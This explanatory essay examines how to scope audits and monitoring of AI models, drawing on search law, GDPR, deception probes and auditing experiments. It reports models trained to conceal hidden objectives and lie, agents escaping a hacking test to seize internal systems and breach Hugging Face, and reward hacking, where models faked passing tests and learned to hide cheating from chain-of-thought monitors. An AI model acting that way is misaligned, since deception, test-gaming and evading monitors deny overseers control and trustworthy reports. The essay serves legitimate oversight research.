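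More access helped with some of these lies and hurt with others. When models denied having knowledge, going from the reply alone to full access raised the score from 0.41 to 0.68 for Mistral and from 0.63 to 0.87 for Qwen. When models picked a wrong answer, going from text and word probabilities to full access, with all the layers, lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.49 for Llama and from 0.56 to 0.47 for Mistral. These lower scores are about what an auditor would get by guessing.

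More data could also lower scores. For probes that saw any layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028. Larger probes scored about 0.03 higher.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned details specific to their training examples. All the training lies came from models instructed to lie, so a probe may partly have learned to recognise the instruction. Extra layers and transcripts would then have let it learn this more thoroughly. OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack failed similarly, because OpenAI looked for the signs people expected.

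In practice, an authorisation to "test for deception" with a probe would therefore cover only the kinds of lie in the probe's training examples. A clean result would be little evidence that the model doesn't lie in other ways. Permission to read more layers wouldn't reliably solve this. The auditor would need more varied examples of lying, and might have to produce them by putting the model under different kinds of pressure, which the authorisation would have to allow.

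This weakness comes from fixed methods as much as from fixed scope. An auditor with standing access who used the same probe would miss the same lies. Standing access would help if it let the auditor notice the failure and build a better probe, but a scoped authorisation could also allow that.

The experiment used probes that could only read the model's internals. It left out much of what a real auditor does, such as altering the activations, retraining the model, inspecting its training data and choosing the next question based on the last answer. A better method might get more from the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor could achieve with each set of resources. But the researchers knew which replies were lies, and an auditor of an unreleased model often won't.

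### Searching for an unknown objective

All three experiments gave the auditor a definite question. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested a more open-ended search, called an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team could uncover the objective with access to the weights and training data, but that the team limited to ordinary queries did not.

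The game is often a good argument for deeper access, but it can't show which part of the access mattered. Teams got the weights and training data together, so a team might have found the objective by reading the data without studying the model's internals. Only one team lost, so skill or luck could also explain part of the difference. A second game, which Sheshadri and colleagues also cite, gives the argument some support because black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

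In AuditBench, the three tools that most helped an AI agent identify hidden behaviours were all black-box. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. They then gave the agent different tools and let it make ten guesses about each model's behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in between 51.6% and 58.0% with the three best tools.

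White-box tools raised the agent's average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone, partly because it followed false leads from noisy readings.

The most useful tool also depended on what the model was hiding. Some models were biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in only one of 16 runs with chat but in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found this favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. No white-box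 tool helped the agent find it.

These results count against assuming that deeper access to a model makes for a better audit, but they don't show that internals are useless for open-ended searches. The agent often used its tools badly, and better agents may learn more from the same activations. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow extra training, and a fault that emerged during ordinary training could be harder to find.

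They also show that a label such as "black-box access" can be misleading in a permission. The best tools worked by starting the model's reply for it, having it continue raw text, or making it write as the user, none of which an ordinary chat window allows. A drafter who wrote "black-box access" with a chat window in mind would unknowingly exclude the most successful methods in the study.

### Access levels

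Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three standard levels of access for outside evaluators, partly to help define the "appropriate" access that the European code requires. Each level includes the ones before it and combines access to the model with information about it and time to study it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, chains of thought, a version that doesn't refuse | System prompt, outline of training topics, summary of internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
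| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, responses of safety filters | Detailed test methods, settings for the model's tools | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations and gradients, direct access to safety filters | Contents of training datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

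According to the paper, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. Goodfire's work on model internals at OpenAI may now be an exception.

Standard levels would avoid a lot of negotiation, since a company and an evaluator could agree on "AL2" and argue only about the exceptions. But the levels depend mostly on how capable or risky the model is, whereas the experiments suggest that the question the evaluator is trying to answer matters at least as much to how much access is needed. A fairness audit of the most powerful model in the world may need little beyond its answers, while a minor update could introduce a new way of lying that answers alone don't reveal.

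The levels also group kinds of access that an auditor may not need together. Activations from one late layer were enough to detect familiar lies, but activations become available only at AL3, along with gradients and full internal test reports. The paper does say that companies can mix levels and treat the options as a menu, which is more useful for a scoped authorisation than the levels themselves.

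Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", while Goyal and colleagues find that auditors can sometimes trade access for data or computing power. The two papers compare somewhat different things, and each seems right about its own cases. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be nearly impossible to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. An auditor also cannot detect a falsified answer from predictions alone, however many they collect. But an auditor without access to the model's internals can measure a fairness gap by asking the model more questions, and can detect familiar kinds of lies almost as well as an auditor with that access.

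For some purposes, a developer could therefore fairly offer more data instead of access to internals. It should have to show that the data can answer the question at hand, because otherwise an auditor may get a clean result without realising that the test could never have found a problem.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how sure the auditor has to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that access be proportional to both an audit's scope and the assurance it is meant to provide. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest reflects the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

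In the lie-detection experiment, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts could reach an AUROC of 0.90 without access to the model's internals. Reaching 0.98 also required access to a layer. "Check whether the model lies" is therefore an incomplete statement of purpose, because it sets no limit on missed lies.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have the power to adjust the scope as problems emerge. This may rarely matter in a fairness audit, but it is close to essential in a search for a hidden objective. In AuditBench, the tool that exposed one secret was useless for another, and nobody could have chosen the right one without already knowing the secret.

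## Where does the comparison between a model and a searched place fail?

A model differs from a house in four ways that matter when writing a warrant to search it. A concept such as deception has no separate location in the model. An inspector who records the model's activations takes away a copy that can be used to investigate other questions later. Much of the evidence doesn't exist until the inspector runs a test. The people whose interests are at stake may not own the model. These differences make it hard to limit an inspection by place, though an authorisation can still limit which tests the inspector runs.

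### A concept without a room

A neuron is a single unit in one layer of a network, and its activation is one number. If each neuron stood for one concept, a warrant could name the neuron for lying. But for years most researchers thought that a network represents a concept as a pattern across several neurons (a distributed representation), and that it fits in more concepts than it has neurons by letting the patterns overlap (superposition).

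Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A fourth neuron would add three more pairs, which could stand for "rain", "debt" and "lying".

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
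| Rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Debt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four neurons now represent six concepts, one for each pair, and 100 neurons would have 4,950 pairs. An inspector allowed to read only neuron 3 couldn't tell chairs, bread and lying apart, because it fires for all three. To detect lying, the inspector has to add the activations of neurons 3 and 4. The sum is 2 for lying and at most 1 for any other single concept. But a text about a chair and a debt makes all four neurons fire, so the sum is also 2, which is a false alarm. A network can still work despite this overlap as long as few concepts are active at once.

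*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still took this view of neurons in August. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged it in October. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) estimates that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The best-known example of a muddled neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

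The same article reports sharp disagreement. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Cammarata himself presents it as a working hypothesis. But other researchers have since reported similar findings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

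### Would readable neurons give a warrant an address?

Specifying an exact location in a model doesn't necessarily limit the subject of a search, even when the neuron there does only one job. Shone and Dunlap describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of a small Llama model, which adds the name "John" to the output. Those numbers identify the neuron as exactly as an address identifies a house. But the neuron adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so permission to read it in a cybersecurity test would also cover questions about the Bible.

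Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons were related to the fact. A list of locations could therefore be very long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Those counts are for general prediction. An audit of one behaviour might need far fewer neurons, but nobody could list them without first studying the model.

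Most probes read the residual stream rather than neurons. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap there even if they don't overlap in the neurons. An inspector could switch to reading neurons, but would lose some accuracy. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), chosen neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

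A drafter might instead name a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of weights across the numbers in a layer, like the sum of neurons 3 and 4 above. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) steered a model towards four different tasks by adding a single direction to its activations at four different strengths, so a direction may not identify a single concept either. Hewitt searched for a direction with this property, so ordinary ones may be more consistent. Steering a model is also different from reading it, but the name of a direction is still weak evidence of what it does.

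The best reply to all this is that a warrant can describe something other than a room. Courts already let a warrant describe the evidence, and a geofence warrant describes a query. For a model, the method of testing may matter more than the location. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes while varying four choices. Each probe was trained on activations recorded while a model processed simple facts under an honest or a dishonest instruction. The wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%.

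They tried only three layers, from about the middle of the model onwards, so depth could matter more than their results suggest. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites experiments in which instructed deception was easiest to read around layer 14 of one model and layer 21 of another. But a permission that named the layer but not the training instructions would still leave the important choice to the inspector.

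### Looking that is also taking

Search law distinguishes looking from taking. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), an officer moved stereo equipment in an apartment to read its serial numbers and wrote them down. The Supreme Court held that moving the equipment was a search but copying the numbers was not a seizure, because the owner still had his stereo. By that reasoning, an inspector who records a model's activations seizes nothing, since the developer still has the model.

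The comparison leaves out most of what the inspector gains. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations. It also presents a method for recovering the user's exact text from recorded activations. The method tries possible first tokens until one produces the recorded activations, then keeps that token and repeats the process for the next. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that a system that logs such activations holds a "functionally lossless copy" of what the user typed.

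The same recording can also be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind when making it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. They tested these models on others that concealed something, such as a secret word. Given activations from a conversation that never mentioned the word, the trained model named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. This approach could also help expose hidden knowledge in another group of models, which had learned the user's gender and learned to deny knowing it.

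These tools are still unreliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test in which about half of their free-text answers were too generic to check. But an inspector who keeps a recording of activations can try again when a better tool comes out. The recording may then reveal more than it does today, so a developer who agrees to it can't know what it will eventually show. A copied hard drive poses a similar problem, as it did for the accountant in Connecticut, but investigators could already read the files when they copied them.

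An authorisation can reduce the problem by limiting what leaves the developer's machines. The method for recovering prompts needs the activations for every token in order. Many deception probes use only the average activation over the reply, and an inspector usually needs only the probe's final score. If the developer's computer calculates the score and deletes the activations, the inspector has no activations to reuse, but nobody can later check whether a better probe would have given a different result.

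### Why rules for records don't fit weights

Copied weights are harder to limit, because there is no equivalent of keeping only the score. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) examines a related problem in American intelligence law. Executive Order 12333 and its guidelines govern how intelligence agencies collect, keep, search and share information about Americans. In November 2024, interim guidance applied those rules to AI models that agencies train on such information. Feldman argues that the rules are designed for separate records, which a set of weights doesn't contain.

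Under the Defense Department's version, for example, an agency may keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. The agency can delete a document from a database, but it can't reliably remove that document's influence from a model without retraining the model. The guidelines also require senior officials to certify, before sharing a large amount of unevaluated data, that a smaller amount wouldn't be enough. Feldman points out that nobody can share "less" of a model. An inspector with one narrow question therefore receives the whole file.

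Feldman's objection to query rules is less convincing for an inspection on the developer's machines. He argues that rules for database searches don't suit prompts, because a search retrieves a stored record, whereas a prompt makes a model generate text. But an agency can log a prompt, require a reason for it and review it afterwards whether or not it retrieves anything, so those rules still work quite well for such an inspection.

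His proposed reform would base an agency's duties on what users of a model can see instead of on what shaped its weights. That could work for an agency using its own model. It would do little to protect a developer whose weights an inspector had copied, because the inspector could run any prompt without any filter that sits outside the model. The interim guidance takes a more useful approach, which Feldman supports: it generally treats an agency that buys a model as not having collected the training data if the agency can't access that data in its original form. By the same logic, an inspector who can query the weights but can't copy them has obtained much less than one who takes a copy.

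### Evidence that the test creates

Entick's papers were in his bureau before the messengers arrived, but a model's activations exist only while it processes an input. An inspector who wants to study them usually has to supply that input, which affects what the inspector finds. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses models that answer falsely only when the prompt contains a trigger. An inspector who leaves out the trigger will find no lie, even though the tendency to lie is already in the weights.

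An inspector may have to run an experiment to determine whether a model lied. Al Zami and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and they take its belief to be what it consistently says under no pressure to lie. An inspector using this definition has to question the model at least twice, once with pressure and once without. Reading a stored transcript of the first conversation would not replace the second.

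Developers can fairly complain that an inspector's test produced the fault it found, since enough unusual prompts will probably make any model misbehave. American courts deal with a similar complaint about police stings by asking whether the defendant was already inclined to commit the crime. An inspector can answer the complaint better than the police can, by running the same test thousands of times under different levels of pressure and reporting how often the model misbehaves at each level. The developer can then judge whether those conditions resemble ordinary use.

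Models also change, and Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) warn in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a company may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version that caused the harm. But the weights of one checkpoint are as fixed as any document, and a cryptographic hash can show that nobody has altered them. If the developer keeps the checkpoint and the inspector records the prompts and settings, another inspector can repeat the test, which isn't possible with a search of a house.

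This difference partly favours scoped authorisations, because the inspector of a model often decides what to do before there is anything to see, and can write that decision down. A load test on a bridge is a closer comparison than a search, since engineers specify the weight and position beforehand and may still be surprised by the result. An exploratory audit works differently, because each result suggests the next prompt.

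### Whose privacy is at stake?

The Fourth Amendment protects people, and in the classic cases the person whose papers were at risk could object to the search, whereas inspecting a model affects several groups with different interests.

The developer wants to protect its trade secrets, which are valuable but aren't private in the way that Wilkes's manuscripts were. Treating the developer as the householder gives the most say over inspection to a company that may have other reasons to avoid it. Cen and colleagues studied criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a commercial program that analyses DNA evidence. Defendants asked to examine its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. An audit of a similar program, FST, had found an undocumented design choice that researchers later showed could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

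Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which the person asking for access must justify it with facts that only access would reveal. A strict particularity rule could put AI inspectors in the same position. Cen and colleagues propose that courts consider relevance, proportionality and reasonable alternatives, which could let a company protect its most sensitive files while giving the other side enough information to test its claim.

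Users have a more traditional privacy interest, since their conversations may contain medical or financial details, but they probably won't know about the inspection. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and that passengers who claimed no interest in a car or in the items seized could not challenge the search. A developer may likewise be unable to assert its users' constitutional rights, although it can raise their privacy as a practical objection. Cen and colleagues cite the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft as a dispute in which users' privacy became an argument against disclosing logs. A company can make this argument sincerely even when it also serves the company's own interests.

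Inspecting a model can also affect people whose words were in the training data, who may never have used the model or heard of the developer. Feldman notes that models sometimes memorise and repeat passages, especially those that appeared often. An inspector testing for memorisation could expose these people's information while trying to protect it, and no one would ask their permission.

The conflict is smaller than it looks for many tests, because they don't require anyone's conversations. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on about 200 statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". A developer couldn't reasonably cite users' privacy to refuse that test, but it could if the inspector wanted to run the trained probe on a month of real chats. No single owner can represent all the interests involved, but an authorisation can address each one separately.

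### A search that reveals only one fact

A better comparison than a house search may be an inspection that shows the officer only the answer to a single question. The Supreme Court doesn't count such inspections as searches.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), drug agents had a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage. The Court said the sniff was not a search because it disclosed only whether the bags contained drugs, although the traveller won because the agents had held his bags for 90 minutes. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), a federal agent tested a trace of white powder that delivery company employees had found when they opened a damaged package. The Court held that this was not a search either, because the test could show only whether the powder was cocaine. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) extended the reasoning to a dog sniff around a car stopped for speeding.

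A probe looks similar because the developer could run it on its own computers and report one result to the inspector, who would never see the weights, the activations or the conversation.

| | Dog sniff | Field test | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material examined | Air around a bag or car | A trace of powder | Activations inside a model |
| Question answered | Is there an illegal drug here? | Is this cocaine? | Do these activations resemble those behind known lies? |
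| Can a correct positive result concern innocent conduct? | Generally no | Generally no | Yes, if the model is playing a role |
| To ask something else | Train another dog | Use another test | Train another probe on the same activations |

The Court's reasoning depends on nobody having a right to possess illegal drugs. In *Caballes*, it distinguished the dog from a heat detector aimed at a house, because the detector might reveal something lawful and private. A probe can be closer to the heat detector. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception probes flagged fiction and role-play, where a false statement may be what the user wanted. Someone could also train a probe to detect a user's politics, which could be harmful even if the probe returned only yes or no.

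False alarms weaken the comparison further. Justice David Souter dissented in *Caballes* partly because real dogs make mistakes, and he cited a study in which they wrongly signalled drugs in 12.5% to 60% of tests. Reducing a probe's false alarms makes it miss more lies. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1% of the honest answers in each set of examples, none of them caught half of the lies on any of four models.

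A probe may also measure something other than what its label suggests. Some of Al Zami and colleagues' examples contain the same reply, "I do not know the answer." On one Llama model, this reply was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. It counted as a lie when the model had shown that it could answer. Detectors based on deceptive role-play separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did, and had mostly been responding to the wording of a denial. A detector built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer separated them on two models, and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

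*Rift* (2026), by contrast, found that deception has a largely shared pattern across models and languages, and that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies perfectly in four other languages. This may be compatible with the findings of Natarajan and colleagues, whose standard probe did very well when a model had been told to lie, but rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies in one test where the model lied under pressure. In each of their ten test sets, they found at least one probe trained for a specific kind of deception that beat the standard probe, but they identified the best one only after seeing the results. In tests on synthetic data, where they knew the kind of deception beforehand, matching probes often did better. A permission for a probe would therefore need to name the kind of lie, much as police need a dog trained to find the drug they are looking for.

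A police dog can learn from drug samples without smelling any suspect's luggage, but a developer or evaluator usually has to train a probe on activations from the inspected model or a closely related one. Somebody therefore needs broad access to the model's internals before anyone can conduct the narrow search. This doesn't have to mean broad access to sensitive content, since simple facts may be enough for training. Karvonen and colleagues could also train their tool on an original model and use it on later fine-tuned versions without retraining it. A separate team could build and test the probe and give the inspector only the result, but someone would have to trust that team.

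The legal comparison could also allow far too much, because if a test that reveals one fact isn't a search, an agency could run as many such tests as it liked without a warrant. Courts might resist this. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they brought a drug dog on to a suspect's porch, and a probe has to go further inside than that. Courts would also have good reason to resist, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. An inspector who can choose the questions and ask enough of them can learn nearly as much as one who reads the file.

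## Should a developer's own monitors be limited in the same way?

A developer can probe its own model as much as it likes without a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and the developer is a private company. Any limit on its monitors has to come from elsewhere, such as privacy law or the developer's own policies. There are good reasons to let monitors examine nearly everything a model does inside the company, but also to restrict what the developer does with the results. One of the reasons for restricting use has no real parallel in search law.

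### When a private search becomes a government search

A private search can count as a government search if the government is involved closely enough. The leading case, *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), concerned drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Federal rules required some tests after serious accidents and allowed railways to conduct others, for instance after a worker broke certain safety rules. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests because the government had overridden conflicting state laws and union agreements, forbidden railways to bargain away the power to test, and claimed a right to some of the results.

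The government still won. The Court found the tests reasonable without a warrant or suspicion of a particular worker, partly because the rules narrowly defined when railways could test and left them little discretion.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) is closer to AI monitoring because it began with an automatic scan. AOL's filter stopped an email after the hash of one attached image matched that of a known image of child abuse. AOL sent the email and all four attachments to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports under federal law, and an analyst opened them all. The Tenth Circuit held that the centre was a governmental body or at least the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search. AOL's filter had identified only one image, so the analyst learned more than AOL knew. A later ruling let prosecutors use the evidence under the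 good-faith exception.

Federal law requires email providers to report child sexual abuse images they find, but expressly doesn't require them to search for them. Courts have relied on this difference. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the Eighth Circuit held that a duty to report does not by itself make a provider a government agent when it chooses to scan.

By that reasoning, California's duty to report serious safety incidents probably does not turn developers' monitoring into a government search. A law that made developers scan every user's conversation for signs of weapons research and send the matches to the police would go further than the optional railway tests, and users could argue that the developer was searching on the government's behalf. Users would have no grounds to complain about a law that only required monitoring of agents in internal tests, since it would not involve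 their conversations. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of law, and *Skinner* suggests that even the law requiring scans of users' conversations might survive if it defined the scan narrowly.

### Looking without a reason

The case for unrestricted monitoring is that someone has to find the first sign of trouble. An outside inspector can often start from an incident report or a complaint. A monitor's job is to produce such reports, so requiring it to have grounds for suspicion before opening a transcript would defeat its purpose.

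A gap in monitoring can leave a developer unaware of what its own agents have done, as happened to OpenAI in July 2026. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on July 20, after a security tool detected unusual activity the day before. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described the company's monitoring as inadequate.

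OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had aimed them mainly at staff using models to write code, and less at research workloads such as the test from which the agents escaped. The company now wants to monitor reasoning wherever a model is connected to tools. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI makes this claim with hindsight, having improved the system after studying the incident, but the claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing.

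More monitoring might not have been enough, though. On June 27 a security tool had alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to the same hacking test and learned that the agents were using an improvised message board, but they let the test continue. After another alert on July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software store. Staff rebuilt the store, and testing resumed two days later.

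So OpenAI had looked and found something alarming two weeks before the breach. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should also pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This seems at least as important as the wider monitoring, since a monitor can't prevent an attack if the people who read its alerts let the agents carry on.

Broad monitoring also leaves records that a developer can search once it knows what to look for. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs and found that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings had become more common during one training run. A developer that had kept only the transcripts it found suspicious at the time could not have measured that trend reliably.

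### When the monitor reads users' conversations

A monitor on a public chatbot reads private conversations, which a monitor on internal tests usually doesn't. European data protection law is a better model for controlling this than a warrant, since no judge could approve each of millions of automatic scans. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies, including American ones that offer services to people in the EU. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Under data minimisation, the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require.

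Neither principle requires suspicion of a particular user. A developer could scan every conversation for attempts to make weapons if it had a legal basis and could show that the scan was necessary and proportionate. But it would have to define the purpose first, and it could not freely reuse the results. If the sales department wanted to use the same scans to find customers likely to cancel, the company would have to show that this new purpose was compatible with the old one or find a separate legal basis. Compatibility would depend on factors such as how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is and how users might be affected. To minimise data, the monitor could scan everything automatically but show staff only the passages it flagged.

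The main weakness of the GDPR's purpose requirement is that the company writes its own statement of purpose, usually without anyone approving it beforehand. A developer could write "safety and service improvement", which would cover almost anything. Regulators can object later and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The GDPR also covers only personal data, so it has little bearing on an agent's transcript from a test that involved no real people.

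The Stored Communications Act of 1986 has a similar effect in American law, though it works differently. It restricts how the government obtains messages from the companies that hold them. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that both a user's prompts and the model's replies count as the contents of communications, so the government needs a warrant for them. Courts have had little chance to decide this. But the government relied on the act when it applied for the 2025 ChatGPT warrant, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. The FBI also got a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

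The act is much more lenient towards the company. It exempts access that the service provider authorises, so it doesn't stop a developer from running a monitor over stored chats. It generally forbids a provider that serves the public from disclosing the contents of those chats, with exceptions such as the user's consent or an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. If the act covers chatbots, a developer may read a conversation to check for misuse but may not pass it to the police unless an exception applies.

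### Training against the monitor

Even a monitor that reads nobody's private messages can do harm if the developer uses its findings carelessly. This is clearest with monitors that read a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer. The reasoning may therefore reveal intentions that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

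If the developer penalises the model whenever the monitor finds a suspicious thought, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better, or by continuing to misbehave without writing about it. Both earn the same reward, so training may strengthen either.

In 2025, OpenAI trained a frontier reasoning model and had GPT-4o read its reasoning for signs of cheating, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. The model often wrote out its plans, using phrases such as "Let's hack". In one programming task, it worked out that the tests checked only whether a function finished successfully, so it wrote one that only returned "true". GPT-4o was good at spotting such plans. But when the researchers penalised the model for having them, it soon learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating much as before, which left OpenAI with less evidence of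 the misconduct.

Later work suggests that this danger isn't limited to written reasoning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model without a chain of thought, so their monitors judged its answers or its activations. In one task, the model could cheat at programming problems by replacing the tests. They ran each version ten times. When a monitor's alarm lowered the model's reward, most runs still ended in cheating, and the model had learned to produce answers or activations that the monitor misjudged.

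Simulated monitors that made mistakes at random gave the model no pattern to learn. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was similar or higher. With the 90% version, cheating earned an expected reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so the model no longer gained by cheating. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

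These results don't justify a complete ban on using monitors in training. In two other tasks, giving medical advice and writing biographies, Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to reduce cheating, in some cases to its level before training. But they found that penalties that gave the model more information about the monitor both suppressed cheating better and taught evasion more often.

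A ban would also be hard to define. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer may use a monitor to find faulty training tasks and then repair them. This doesn't penalise the model for suspicious reasoning, but over many training runs the repairs could still favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice. Banning such repairs would be undesirable because developers would have to leave known faults in place.

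Developers have also broken the simplest version of the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to Anthropic's reward calculation. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI later disclosed that some of the software grading its models in training had also received their reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the models had learned not to mention worrying goals, and noted that OpenAI's tests could have missed such an effect.

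Some of the damage may be repairable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The stage aims to increase the conditional mutual information *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*), which measures how much reading the reasoning *Z* reduces uncertainty about the output *O* for someone who already knows the prompt *X*. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't show the model what any particular monitor looks for.

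They tried it on a model they had trained to hide its cheating. The repair raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the cheating, so a developer would do better to avoid the damage than to repair it.

Even if a developer keeps its monitors out of training, training can still make a model's reasoning misleading or hard to interpret. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that rewards that measured the wrong thing could make reasoning misleading. In one task, models wrote up to three times the word limit while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a penalty for long reasoning that led a model to use abbreviations nobody could interpret with confidence.

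This research supports restricting how developers use their monitors' findings much more than restricting what the monitors may read. A monitor puts little pressure on the model to hide anything if it never affects training, even if it reads every transcript, though a model may behave differently if it knows that someone reads its reasoning. A monitor that reads only a small sample can do more damage if its verdicts feed into the reward, so limiting how many transcripts a monitor may open would not address the main problem.

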